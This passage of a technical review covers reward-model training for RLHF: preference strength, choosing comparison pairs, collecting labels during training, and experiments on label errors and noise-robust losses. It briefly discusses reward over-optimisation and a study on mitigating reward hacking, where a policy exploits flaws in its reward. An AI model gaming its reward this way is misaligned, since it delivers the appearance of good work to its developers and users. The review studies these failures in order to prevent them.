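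Developers can also keep all the pairs and use the strength of each preference in training. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade how much better the chosen response was. They then trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the difference was larger. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 60.8% to 61.7%.

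*ResponseRank* (2025) reports a stronger result from using agreement among labellers as a measure of preference strength. On a dataset with four labels per pair, the method raised the *RewardBench* score by 3 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, or matched that training's score with about 30% fewer pairs. The saving matters most to developers who already collect several labels per pair, since agreement can't be measured from a single label. Labellers' response time, which can be recorded at no extra cost, was not a useful measure of preference strength.

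### Effects on the trained policy

Most of these experiments test only the reward model. Pukdee and colleagues do not settle how their results affect the policy. Wang and colleagues trained policies with their improved reward models, but not with the ones trained on each tenth of the data.

The formula for best-of-N pairs suggests that N also affects policy training. Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses and the reward model learned exactly $(N-1)\log u$. The standard deviation of the reward over the reference policy's responses is then $N-1$, so a larger N raises the reward variance and should speed up learning. Under a KL penalty, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal policy is proportional to $u^{(N-1)/\beta}$, which gives exactly the best-of-N policy when $\beta = 1$. Raising N without raising $\beta$ therefore moves the policy further from the reference, where errors on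 rare responses do more damage.

The choice of rejected response may matter too. Training makes top responses common, so the reward model has to tell them apart. With N = 16, about 5% of the comparisons are between two responses from the top tenth if the rejected response is picked at random, and practically none are if it is the worst response.

The available evidence doesn't support this worry. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on half of a dataset of human comparisons of summaries, then used it to label new pairs of summaries written by the starting policy. They retrained the reward model on an equal mixture of the human and new pairs. The win rate below is how often a separate preference model preferred the best of 64 summaries to the starting policy's summaries.

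| New pairs | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of N and a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst of N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gave the highest accuracy and the highest win rate. When GPT-4 compared policies trained with PPO, it also preferred the policy trained with this reward model to one whose reward model was trained on all the human comparisons. Pairing the best response with a random one lowered accuracy but still raised the win rate, another case in which accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide.

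However, the annotator was an imperfect reward model, which labels pairs with wide gaps more reliably than pairs with narrow ones. As N grew, the gaps widened and the labels became more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. With a perfect annotator, the advantage of best-and-worst pairs might be smaller.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, trained policies with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. A language model scored every response from 0 to 9. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points worked best, as did pairs with high scores. Selecting pairs in this way, and mixing the policy's own responses with those of other models, raised the average over six benchmarks by about 2.5 points. The benefit of moderate gaps agrees with the other evidence, but the benefit of high scores may be specific to DPO. DPO trains the policy directly on the chosen responses, so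 their quality matters more than it would for a reward model, which must also give bad responses low scores.

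## Experiments on collecting comparisons during training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers collected all the comparisons before training the policy. As the policy changes, more of those comparisons cover responses that it no longer produces. A developer can instead keep collecting labels on the policy's new responses during training. One simulation that did this needed about a tenth as many labels, although the researchers also changed other parts of the training.

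### Why a fixed dataset ages

Suppose one caveat improves an answer and ten spoil it, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per caveat. The starting policy rarely writes more than one caveat, so a reward model fitted to its answers adds to the score for each one. Training the policy against that score produces answers full of caveats, and a reward model fitted to those answers would subtract for each caveat instead. More labels on the starting policy's answers would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the added amount more precise.

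Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, the best setting depends on which responses are common in the data. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses then generally lead to the wrong setting for a later policy. This argument doesn't apply to a reward model flexible enough to match the true reward everywhere, but with a limited number of labels, such a model would still have learned from few of the responses that training makes common.

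*D2PO* (2024) measured the resulting fall in accuracy on artificial tasks with a known true reward, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. It trained each reward model on 50,000 comparisons, then tested it on pairs from the current policy as the policy's training went on. Accuracy fell on most tasks, at some points to about chance.

Part of such a fall could come from the policy's responses becoming more alike, which makes any pair harder to rank. But reward models that kept receiving new labels stayed as accurate or improved, using at most 5,600 labels in total. Updating the reward model helped less on more realistic prompts, with an existing reward model as the annotator.

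Data from a deployed chat model show a similar gap. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models tested on later batches, which they hadn't trained on, ordered 55–60% of pairs correctly for static chats and 50–55% for interactive chats. A reward model whose training data included the newest batch ordered 74.2% of that batch's static pairs and 66.9% of its interactive pairs correctly. Batches can also differ in their prompts and labelling, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole gap.

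A reward model trained on comparisons of other models' responses can be inaccurate on the responses of the model being trained, even at the start of training. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on responses from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others that agreed with human assessors on only 56% of response pairs from the model the developers wanted to train.

However, a reward doesn't always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 25,600 answers from a changing policy, these probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, and the gap between the reward and actual correctness didn't grow. The questions had an answer key, and a correct answer stays correct however the policy words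 it. Preferences about tone or length may carry over less well to a changed policy's answers.

### Reusing the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. They weight each old comparison based on how much more probable its two responses have become under the current policy, retrain the reward model with those weights, and continue training the policy. With a simulated annotator and a one-billion-parameter policy, retraining the reward model twice this way raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

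The weights probably account for only part of this gain. At each retraining, the team also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The weights also varied little, because the team raised them to the power 0.001 to limit noise. A pair that had become a million times less probable counted about 1% less.

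### Repeated labelling rounds

As early as 2022, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), they did this because the reward models were unreliable at high scores, where the earlier data contained few responses.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses. As the model improved, labellers marked far more pairs as nearly equal and far fewer as clearly different. Labels on nearly equal pairs are useful only if labellers can see how the responses differ.

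Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and new labels on 1,000 prompts per round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never fully disappeared, and for most methods the gains slowed after the third round. Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model four times as much data, which probably explains part of its advantage.

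Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests one reason is that feedback can't easily correct an error once the policy has stopped producing varied responses.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

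The largest reported savings come from a Google DeepMind team. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared four procedures, all starting from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | After all labels are in |
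| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Retrained from the start each round |
| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The most informative pair out of 16 | After every 64 labels |

The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses, with 200,000 for training and 1,000 for the final test. The annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so when two responses had close scores, the label often favored the lower-scoring one.

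The two online procedures make a small update to the reward model, and then to the policy, after each batch of 64 labels. The policy learns from the labelled pairs and from the candidates that the reward model scores highest and lowest, including candidates for another 64 prompts that receive no labels in that step.

### Choosing the pair by disagreement

Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs. To choose one, Asghari and colleagues estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each pair. A large network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small network called a head turns that list into a score. The team added 100 more heads, which together increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

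Each extra head sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Where the labels give enough evidence, the learned network compensates for the random one, and the heads' predictions converge. On unfamiliar responses, the random networks still affect the predictions, so the heads disagree.

For every pair, each head predicts the probability that the first response wins. The procedure selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance for labeling. If half the heads predict 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth. If all the heads predict 50%, the variance is zero, although the outcome of the comparison is just as uncertain.

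This rule avoids pairs of near-copies, unlike a rule that picks near-ties, because every head gives the two responses nearly equal scores and so the variance is low. The variance is also low when every head predicts an easy win for the same response. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

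### The term that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this with a small change to the training signal. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the signal is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. If the reward model predicts that $y$ wins 80% of the time, then without the nudge the signals are +0.3 for $y$ and −0.3 for $y'$. The nudge makes the push upwards slightly stronger than the push downwards. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

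Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also helped, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge. The nudge plausibly worked because lowering a response's probability doesn't control where that probability goes, and repeated reductions may move it to text unlike either response.

Each token comes from the policy's five most probable tokens, so adding a positive constant to every signal shifts probability towards those tokens and away from the rest. If the responses were exact random samples from the policy, the constant would have no effect on average.

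### The measured tenfold gain

The team used the simulated annotator to measure each policy's win rate against the starting policy on the 1,000 test prompts. Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000.

This tenfold gain comes from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the choice of pairs contributes. The procedures also trained the policy differently. For every 64 labels, the offline procedure used 128 ordered pairs of random responses, without the nudge, while the online procedures used 512 ordered pairs, most of them chosen for their high and low scores. Asghari and colleagues tuned each procedure separately, but some of the gain may come from using the reward model better rather than from collecting better labels.

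### The projected thousandfold gain

The team also projects that a million labels collected with information-directed exploration would match a billion collected offline. For this they fitted each procedure's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve reaches 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Each tenfold increase in labels divides the share of losses by $10^b$. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match $n$ labels from the better procedure:

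$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{explore}}}\right)^{b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}}.$$

If $b$ is larger for exploration, the advantage grows with the number of labels. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 about 70.

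The curve's shape is reasonable. If the policy's reward advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, as in the offline experiments, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the share of losses eventually falls roughly as a power of that number. But the curve assumes that both procedures approach a 100% win rate. If exploration's win rate levels off below that, its advantage over the other procedure could shrink or stop growing.

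With 200,000 training prompts, the projection also has to extend the offline curve far beyond the data, by a factor of at least 5,000, compared with at least 5 for the exploration curve. The thousandfold figure is therefore a guess about untested amounts of data, unlike the tenfold figure, which was measured.

### Labels from a simulated annotator

One simulated annotator both supplied all the training labels and judged the final policies. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the policy learned that annotator's preferences, which may differ from what people want.

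The annotator also makes only the kind of random errors the reward model assumes, so its errors average out, unlike consistent human errors. If people overrate confident answers, for example, a policy that learns quickly could become overconfident sooner, and each new batch of labels would reinforce that overconfidence.

Choosing pairs by disagreement could make this worse if the chosen pairs are also the hardest for people to judge. For example, two long arguments for the same conclusion might differ in important ways that a hurried labeller would miss. The simulated annotator doesn't make errors caused by fatigue or incomplete reading.

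Asghari and colleagues argue that results with this annotator are more likely to carry over to people because the annotator is much larger than the policy and the reward model, which makes its choices hard to imitate. This argument addresses the concern that the annotator's preferences are too simple, but not the concern about consistent human errors.

### Active selection that did no better than chance

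In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from choosing pairs by a rule instead of at random. They trained policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. Their rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then took the pairs from these prompts with the widest gap in reward, as implied by the policy's own probabilities. With several judges, win rates were not consistently better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

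This result is limited evidence against choosing by disagreement, because the widest estimated gaps often mark easy comparisons and the rule used no ensemble to measure uncertainty. It does show that a selection rule that takes extra work needs to be compared with random pairs from the same current policy, since those pairs already benefit from being up to date.

Selecting pairs did help in one unstable case. When the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed.

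### Exploration bonuses

Choosing among 16 candidates can't help if the policy never writes a good one. An exploration bonus instead changes the training objective so the policy tries responses about which little is known.

An earlier method adds an exploration bonus by training the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to make the best achievable KL-penalised reward as high as possible. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Adding the same amount to every response's score increases the bonus without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. With some other penalties, the bonus even favours responses that the reference policy already produces often. Practical versions had worked partly because their approximations departed from the theory.

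Li and colleagues designed a bonus that favours rarely written responses. After three rounds of online training under a KL penalty, win rates against the starting model were about 1 to 3 points higher with the bonus than without it. The gain was larger on mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in two attempts, where the average share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62%. These runs used an automatic checker, so they show that exploration helps when good responses are rare, but not that it reduces the need for human labels.

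*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest bonus to pairs that differ in features past comparisons covered poorly. The bonus behaves much like the standard error $\sqrt{v^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}v}$ in the theory of linear rewards. After three rounds, the win rate rose from 72.5% to 74.1% on prompts like those in training, and from 91.2% to 92.8% on a general set. Simulated annotators supplied the preferences in these tests too.

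A gain of one or two points in win rate isn't directly comparable to a tenfold saving in labels. Bonus experiments usually fix the number of labels and measure the rise in win rate, whereas the DeepMind figure measures the reduction in labels needed to reach a given win rate. When returns to data are logarithmic, even a small rise in win rate can require many more labels. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on active exploration, which used a much narrower range of prompts, at two to five times.

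### Organising labels during training

Offline labelling is easy to organise because many people can work on the whole dataset at once. In the DeepMind procedure, the next 64 pairs don't exist until the model has learned from the previous 64. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 313 batches, and a million takes 15,625. If each batch took an hour to label, 20,000 labels would take 13 days of round-the-clock work and a million would take about 21 months, not counting training time.

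Asghari and colleagues expect periodic collection to work better as the rounds get shorter, but their periodic procedure retrains both models each round, so shorter rounds require more computation. Incremental updates avoid most of that extra computation, but training still has to wait for labellers. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but more of the labels would be for responses from an outdated policy.

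## Experiments that add label errors on purpose

Nobody knows which labels in a human dataset are wrong, so the harm the errors do is hard to measure directly. Researchers therefore reverse a known share of the labels, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. In these experiments, random errors do surprisingly little harm until about a third of the labels are flipped, but errors that follow a pattern do much more.

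### What a noise rate counts

If an experimenter replaces a share $r$ of the labels with coin tosses, half of the replacements match the original labels by chance, so the flip rate is $r/2$. Replacing half of the labels this way flips 25% of them. Replacing all of them flips 50%, and the labels then carry no information.

The error rate after flipping labels also depends on the starting labels. A dataset labelled by a gold reward model contains no errors until the experimenter adds them, but a human dataset already has some. If its error rate is $e$ and the experimenter flips a share $f$ of the labels at random, the new error rate is $e(1-f) + f(1-e)$. With $e$ = 20% and $f$ = 30%, the new rate is 38% rather than the sum of 50%, because some flips correct existing errors.

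Two datasets with the same flip rate can also have errors on different kinds of pairs. Random flips are equally likely on every pair. When labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, as in the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues, most errors fall on near-ties. A third kind of error depends on a visible feature of the pair, such as response length.

### Reward-model accuracy under random flips

In 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reported flipping labels at random in four public datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, although the paper describes accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% are flipped.

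Expressing accuracy as a share of the best accuracy makes a reward model look better than it is, because random guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If the best accuracy were 70%, random guessing would achieve 71% of it. A reward model that kept 95% of the best accuracy would keep about five-sixths of its advantage over chance, while one that kept 79% would keep about a quarter. Llama 2 7B kept 79% on HH-RLHF, but every model kept at least 92% on UltraFeedback and a set of votes from Chatbot Arena.

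The reward models' confidence changed much more than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved towards 50% on nearly all pairs. This matches the theory, in which a model that fits the flipped labels perfectly at a flip rate of 30% never gives a response more than a 70% chance of winning. For one model trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 18 percentage points to 9, because the model had been overconfident.

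### Policy quality under the same kind of flips

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label errors affect policies in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. A 770-million-parameter policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team grouped these into four pairs and labelled them with the gold model. They then added errors to the labels, trained the policy with DPO, and used the gold reward to measure how often the new policy beat the original one.

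Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still beat its starting version more than half the time, but at 50%, training made the policy worse.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared random flips with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model and with labels from a gold reward with normal noise added. At equal error rates, all three did about the same damage. This is surprising because the last two put more of their errors on near-ties, where a mistake should do little harm. A likely reason is that this difference in where errors fall fades at high error rates. For summaries, at a 20% error rate, a pair whose rewards differed by 2 had about a 10% chance of a wrong label under Bradley–Terry noise. Reaching 40% required so much added randomness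 that the same pair had a 37% chance, nearly as high as under random flips. At low error rates, the win rate fell too little for a difference to show.

### How far the two results conflict

The two experiments mostly cover different parts of similar curves, which is why errors seem to hardly matter in one and to matter a great deal in the other. Both curves are nearly flat at low error rates and steep towards 50%. The factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ from the theory of single labels explains this shape, since it leaves at most 64% of the information at a flip rate of 10%, 16% at 30% and 1% at 45%. Under the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to human comparisons, even losing 84% of the information would lower a reward model's accuracy by only about three points.

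Accuracy can also stay high while the policy suffers, because flips shrink score differences more readily than they change the order. Suppose the gold model always prefers the better response, and DPO fits the flipped labels exactly. On a given pair, training then multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Gao, Alon and Metzler used, the odds rise 81-fold at a flip rate of 10%, 5.4-fold at 30% and only 1.5-fold at 45%. They also tried a stronger KL penalty to protect against the errors, but it didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate. That fits this explanation, since a stronger penalty makes the policy move even less.

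Label errors may also do more harm on the rare responses that optimisation makes common, because there are few other labels there to offset a wrong one. Neither experiment tests this, but it could help explain why accuracy predicted PPO results less well than best-of-N results for Wen and colleagues' ten reward models.

Dataset size probably doesn't explain the difference. The four public datasets had at most 200,000 comparisons each. If Gao, Alon and Metzler used every training prompt, they had about 370,000 pairs of summaries and 640,000 pairs of dialogue replies. More data should have made their policies less sensitive to random errors, not more.

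### Random labels on a graded scale

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested random errors with a newer base model and graded labels. Labellers for the HelpSteer2 dataset had rated each pair on a seven-step scale, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). The team replaced a share of the labels with steps drawn at random, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 8,700 pairs to predict the step.

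A step chosen at random has a three-in-seven chance of indicating the wrong preference and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie. If a tie counts as half an error, the flip rate is again half the share of labels replaced.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | *RewardBench* | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
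| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

RM-Bench is another set of test pairs, some built so that the worse response is longer and better formatted. On both tests, the last drop in accuracy is the largest, as in the earlier experiments. Accuracy on *RewardBench* starts to fall sooner, perhaps because errors average out less with only 8,700 pairs.

Small differences in this table mean little. The model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8% on the reasoning part of *RewardBench*, while the model with half its labels intact scored only 61.9%.

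Afsharrad and colleagues found almost no damage when they instead moved labels up or down by one step, even when they moved every label (84.6% on *RewardBench*). A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. The result therefore shows only that a reward model tolerates errors in how strongly one response is preferred, and most datasets don't record that strength.

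### Errors that depend on the pair

Random label errors partly cancel because similar pairs mostly keep their correct labels, but errors don't cancel when similar pairs all receive the same wrong label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated such errors with a formula based on the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and the difference in their implied rewards. They reversed every pair with a value above 0.8 and adjusted the formula to control the share of pairs reversed.

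The table shows results for a policy with a billion parameters trained with ordinary DPO. Accuracy measures how often the policy's implied reward favours the better response in correctly labelled test pairs. The win rate is against the starting model, with a language model as judge. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses differ so much that they are easy to tell apart.

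| Share of pairs reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, accuracy | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67.0% | 60.1% | 56.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |

Accuracy falls almost in a straight line, without the flat stretch seen with random flips, probably because the policy learned the pattern of errors. If it had learned this pattern perfectly, it would have reversed its judgment on exactly the affected kinds of pairs. Its accuracy would then have been about 89%, 79%, 70% and 60% on HH_Golden as the errors increased, and about 64%, 61%, 57% and 54% on UltraFeedback. All eight measured accuracies are within five points of these figures.

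The experiment also measured accuracy and win rate on the same policies, and the two did not always change together. On HH_Golden, reversing 10% of the pairs left accuracy at 93.5% but made the policy worse than the model it started from. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell nearly to chance while the win rate dipped and then recovered. With 1,000 test prompts, the random error in a win rate is about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the recovery. It might come from differences between training runs, or the reversed pairs may have taught the policy something that happened to raise its score with the judge.

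### The loss that divides by 1 − 2ε

If the flip rate is known, a developer can change the loss so that, on average, training on flipped labels gives the same result as training on correct ones. Let $\ell_1$ be the ordinary loss on a pair when the label names response 1, and $\ell_2$ the loss when it names response 2. We want replacements $L_1$ and $L_2$ whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss for the correct label, whichever response that is:

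$$(1-\varepsilon)L_1 + \varepsilon L_2 = \ell_1, \qquad \varepsilon L_1 + (1-\varepsilon)L_2 = \ell_2.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $L_2$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, the solution is

$$L_1 = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1 - \varepsilon\,\ell_2}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and $L_2$ is the same with the two losses swapped. *Provably Robust DPO* uses this loss to train policies, under the name rDPO.

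The correction removes the bias but adds noise. A flip changes the loss on a pair from $L_1$ to $L_2$ or back, and the difference between them is $(\ell_1-\ell_2)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\ell_2-\ell_1$ is simply the difference in score, $\Delta$. The flips therefore give the loss on one pair a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\Delta^2,$$

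which is $0.14\Delta^2$ at a flip rate of 10%, $1.3\Delta^2$ at 30% and about $25\Delta^2$ at 45%. Averaging over many pairs reduces the variance, but at high flip rates it takes a great many.

As $\Delta$ grows, $\ell_1$ approaches zero and $\ell_2$ grows without limit, so $L_1$ falls towards minus infinity. This is a further problem for large networks, because a network that can memorise individual labels can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

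Two other changes to the loss avoid this. One trains the model towards a preference of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainty, and its DPO version is called cDPO. The other applies the loss to $q$, from the theory of flipped labels. The table uses Xu and colleagues' formula for each loss to show how strongly one label pushes the score difference towards the labelled response when $\varepsilon$ = 30%.

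| Model's probability that the label is right | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Softened label | Loss applied to $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The corrected loss has its largest gradient on labels that the model considers unlikely, and the gradient doesn't vanish when the model is nearly certain. The loss applied to $q$ has little gradient on a label that the model considers very unlikely. This reduces the effect of flipped labels, but it also slows the correction of the model's own mistakes.

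### Gains from a single rate and from a rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues compared these losses on their pair-dependent errors. Their own method, FA-DPO, applies the loss to $q$ but estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. It alternates between training the policy and fitting a small model that predicts the flip rate from response lengths. The figures below are for HH_Golden.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% reversed | Win rate, 10% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, 40% reversed |
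|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 93.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Softened labels | 93.2% | 57.0% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| Corrected loss | 96.7% | 82.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| Separate rate for each pair | 99.2% | 88.9% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

The corrected loss recovered most of the lost win rate when 10% of the pairs were reversed. At 40%, it recovered about half and no longer improved accuracy. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the win rate at every error level, including zero. The loss assumes a single error rate, which is the wrong model for these errors, so some of this weakness comes from that mismatch rather than from the variance.

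FA-DPO's near-perfect accuracy is partly due to the design of the test. Length helped determine which pairs the team reversed, and the repair also used length. Without any added errors, FA-DPO's win rate was within two points of ordinary DPO's on both datasets, so if these datasets contain natural errors, trying to correct them helped little.

### A few clean labels

Estimating a separate error rate for each item from noisy labels alone requires an assumption about what the errors depend on. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small set of correct labels, obtained by keeping 5% of the training labels clean. Each label marks a single response as good or bad rather than comparing responses. A small network estimates the probability that each response was mislabeled. Training adjusts these estimates until the noisy labels, after being corrected with the estimates, match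 the clean labels of similar responses. The corrected loss then uses the estimated rates.

The table gives the share of the variation in the true labels that each version explained on clean test data. The share is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
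| Corrected loss, one rate for all labels | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Separate rates, loss applied to $q$ | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Separate rates, corrected loss | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Both parts of the method helped, and estimating separate rates helped more. Here the corrected loss did better than the loss applied to $q$, despite having higher variance. In another test, with error rates up to 20%, the method still worked well with a fifth of the clean labels, or about 1% of the training data.

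The gains carried over to policies. Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against reward models for safety. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, the policy scored 0.67 when trained with the uncorrected reward model and 0.79 with the corrected one. The best rival method, which also used the clean labels, reached 0.75. The main comparison covers 20 other methods but no reward model trained on the clean labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy 95% contributed.

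### Reversing or removing doubtful labels

Another repair changes the labels themselves. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a version of DPO, uses the policy's current preferences as evidence about each label. It gives each pair three weights, for keeping the label, reversing it and treating the pair as a tie. If the policy strongly prefers the response labeled worse, most of the weight goes to reversing the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO because an untrained policy's preferences are poor evidence.

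With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the policy trained with *PLC-DPO* won 61.9% of comparisons against a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. It won 66.9% both with 5% flipped and with none flipped. The method therefore lost little to the added errors, but most of its advantage did not come from repairing them. The test has only 80 questions, so the random error in each figure is about 5 points. *ROPO*, which filters out suspicious pairs and uses a noise-tolerant loss, won 56.9% at the 30% flip rate, too close to *PLC-DPO* for a test this small to separate them. An rDPO in the same comparison fell to 26.9%, but the paper credits it to different researchers from those behind the corrected loss, so the result isn't clear evidence against that loss.

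Reversing labels seemed to work better than only giving doubtful ones less weight. On UltraFeedback with its original labels, the full method averaged a 59.0% win rate over four tests, compared with 53.4% for a version that only reduced the weights. The danger is that the method treats the policy's errors as labelling errors. With 20% of the labels flipped, a flipped pair received a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

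A developer can also drop pairs that are nearly tied. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs whose gold rewards differed enough to imply that one response would be preferred at least 80% of the time. This removed more than half of the data, but it consistently raised the win rate when the label errors were concentrated on near-ties. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because those errors are as common on pairs with wide gaps as on near-ties. The filter used the gold reward, so it would probably help less if the developer had only a learned reward model.

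### A reward model less sensitive to errors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model's last layer rather than the labels. The modified model represents each response by non-negative features, most of them close to zero, and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. This change is meant to stop the model from relying on many weak cues, such as length, that happen to fit the labels.

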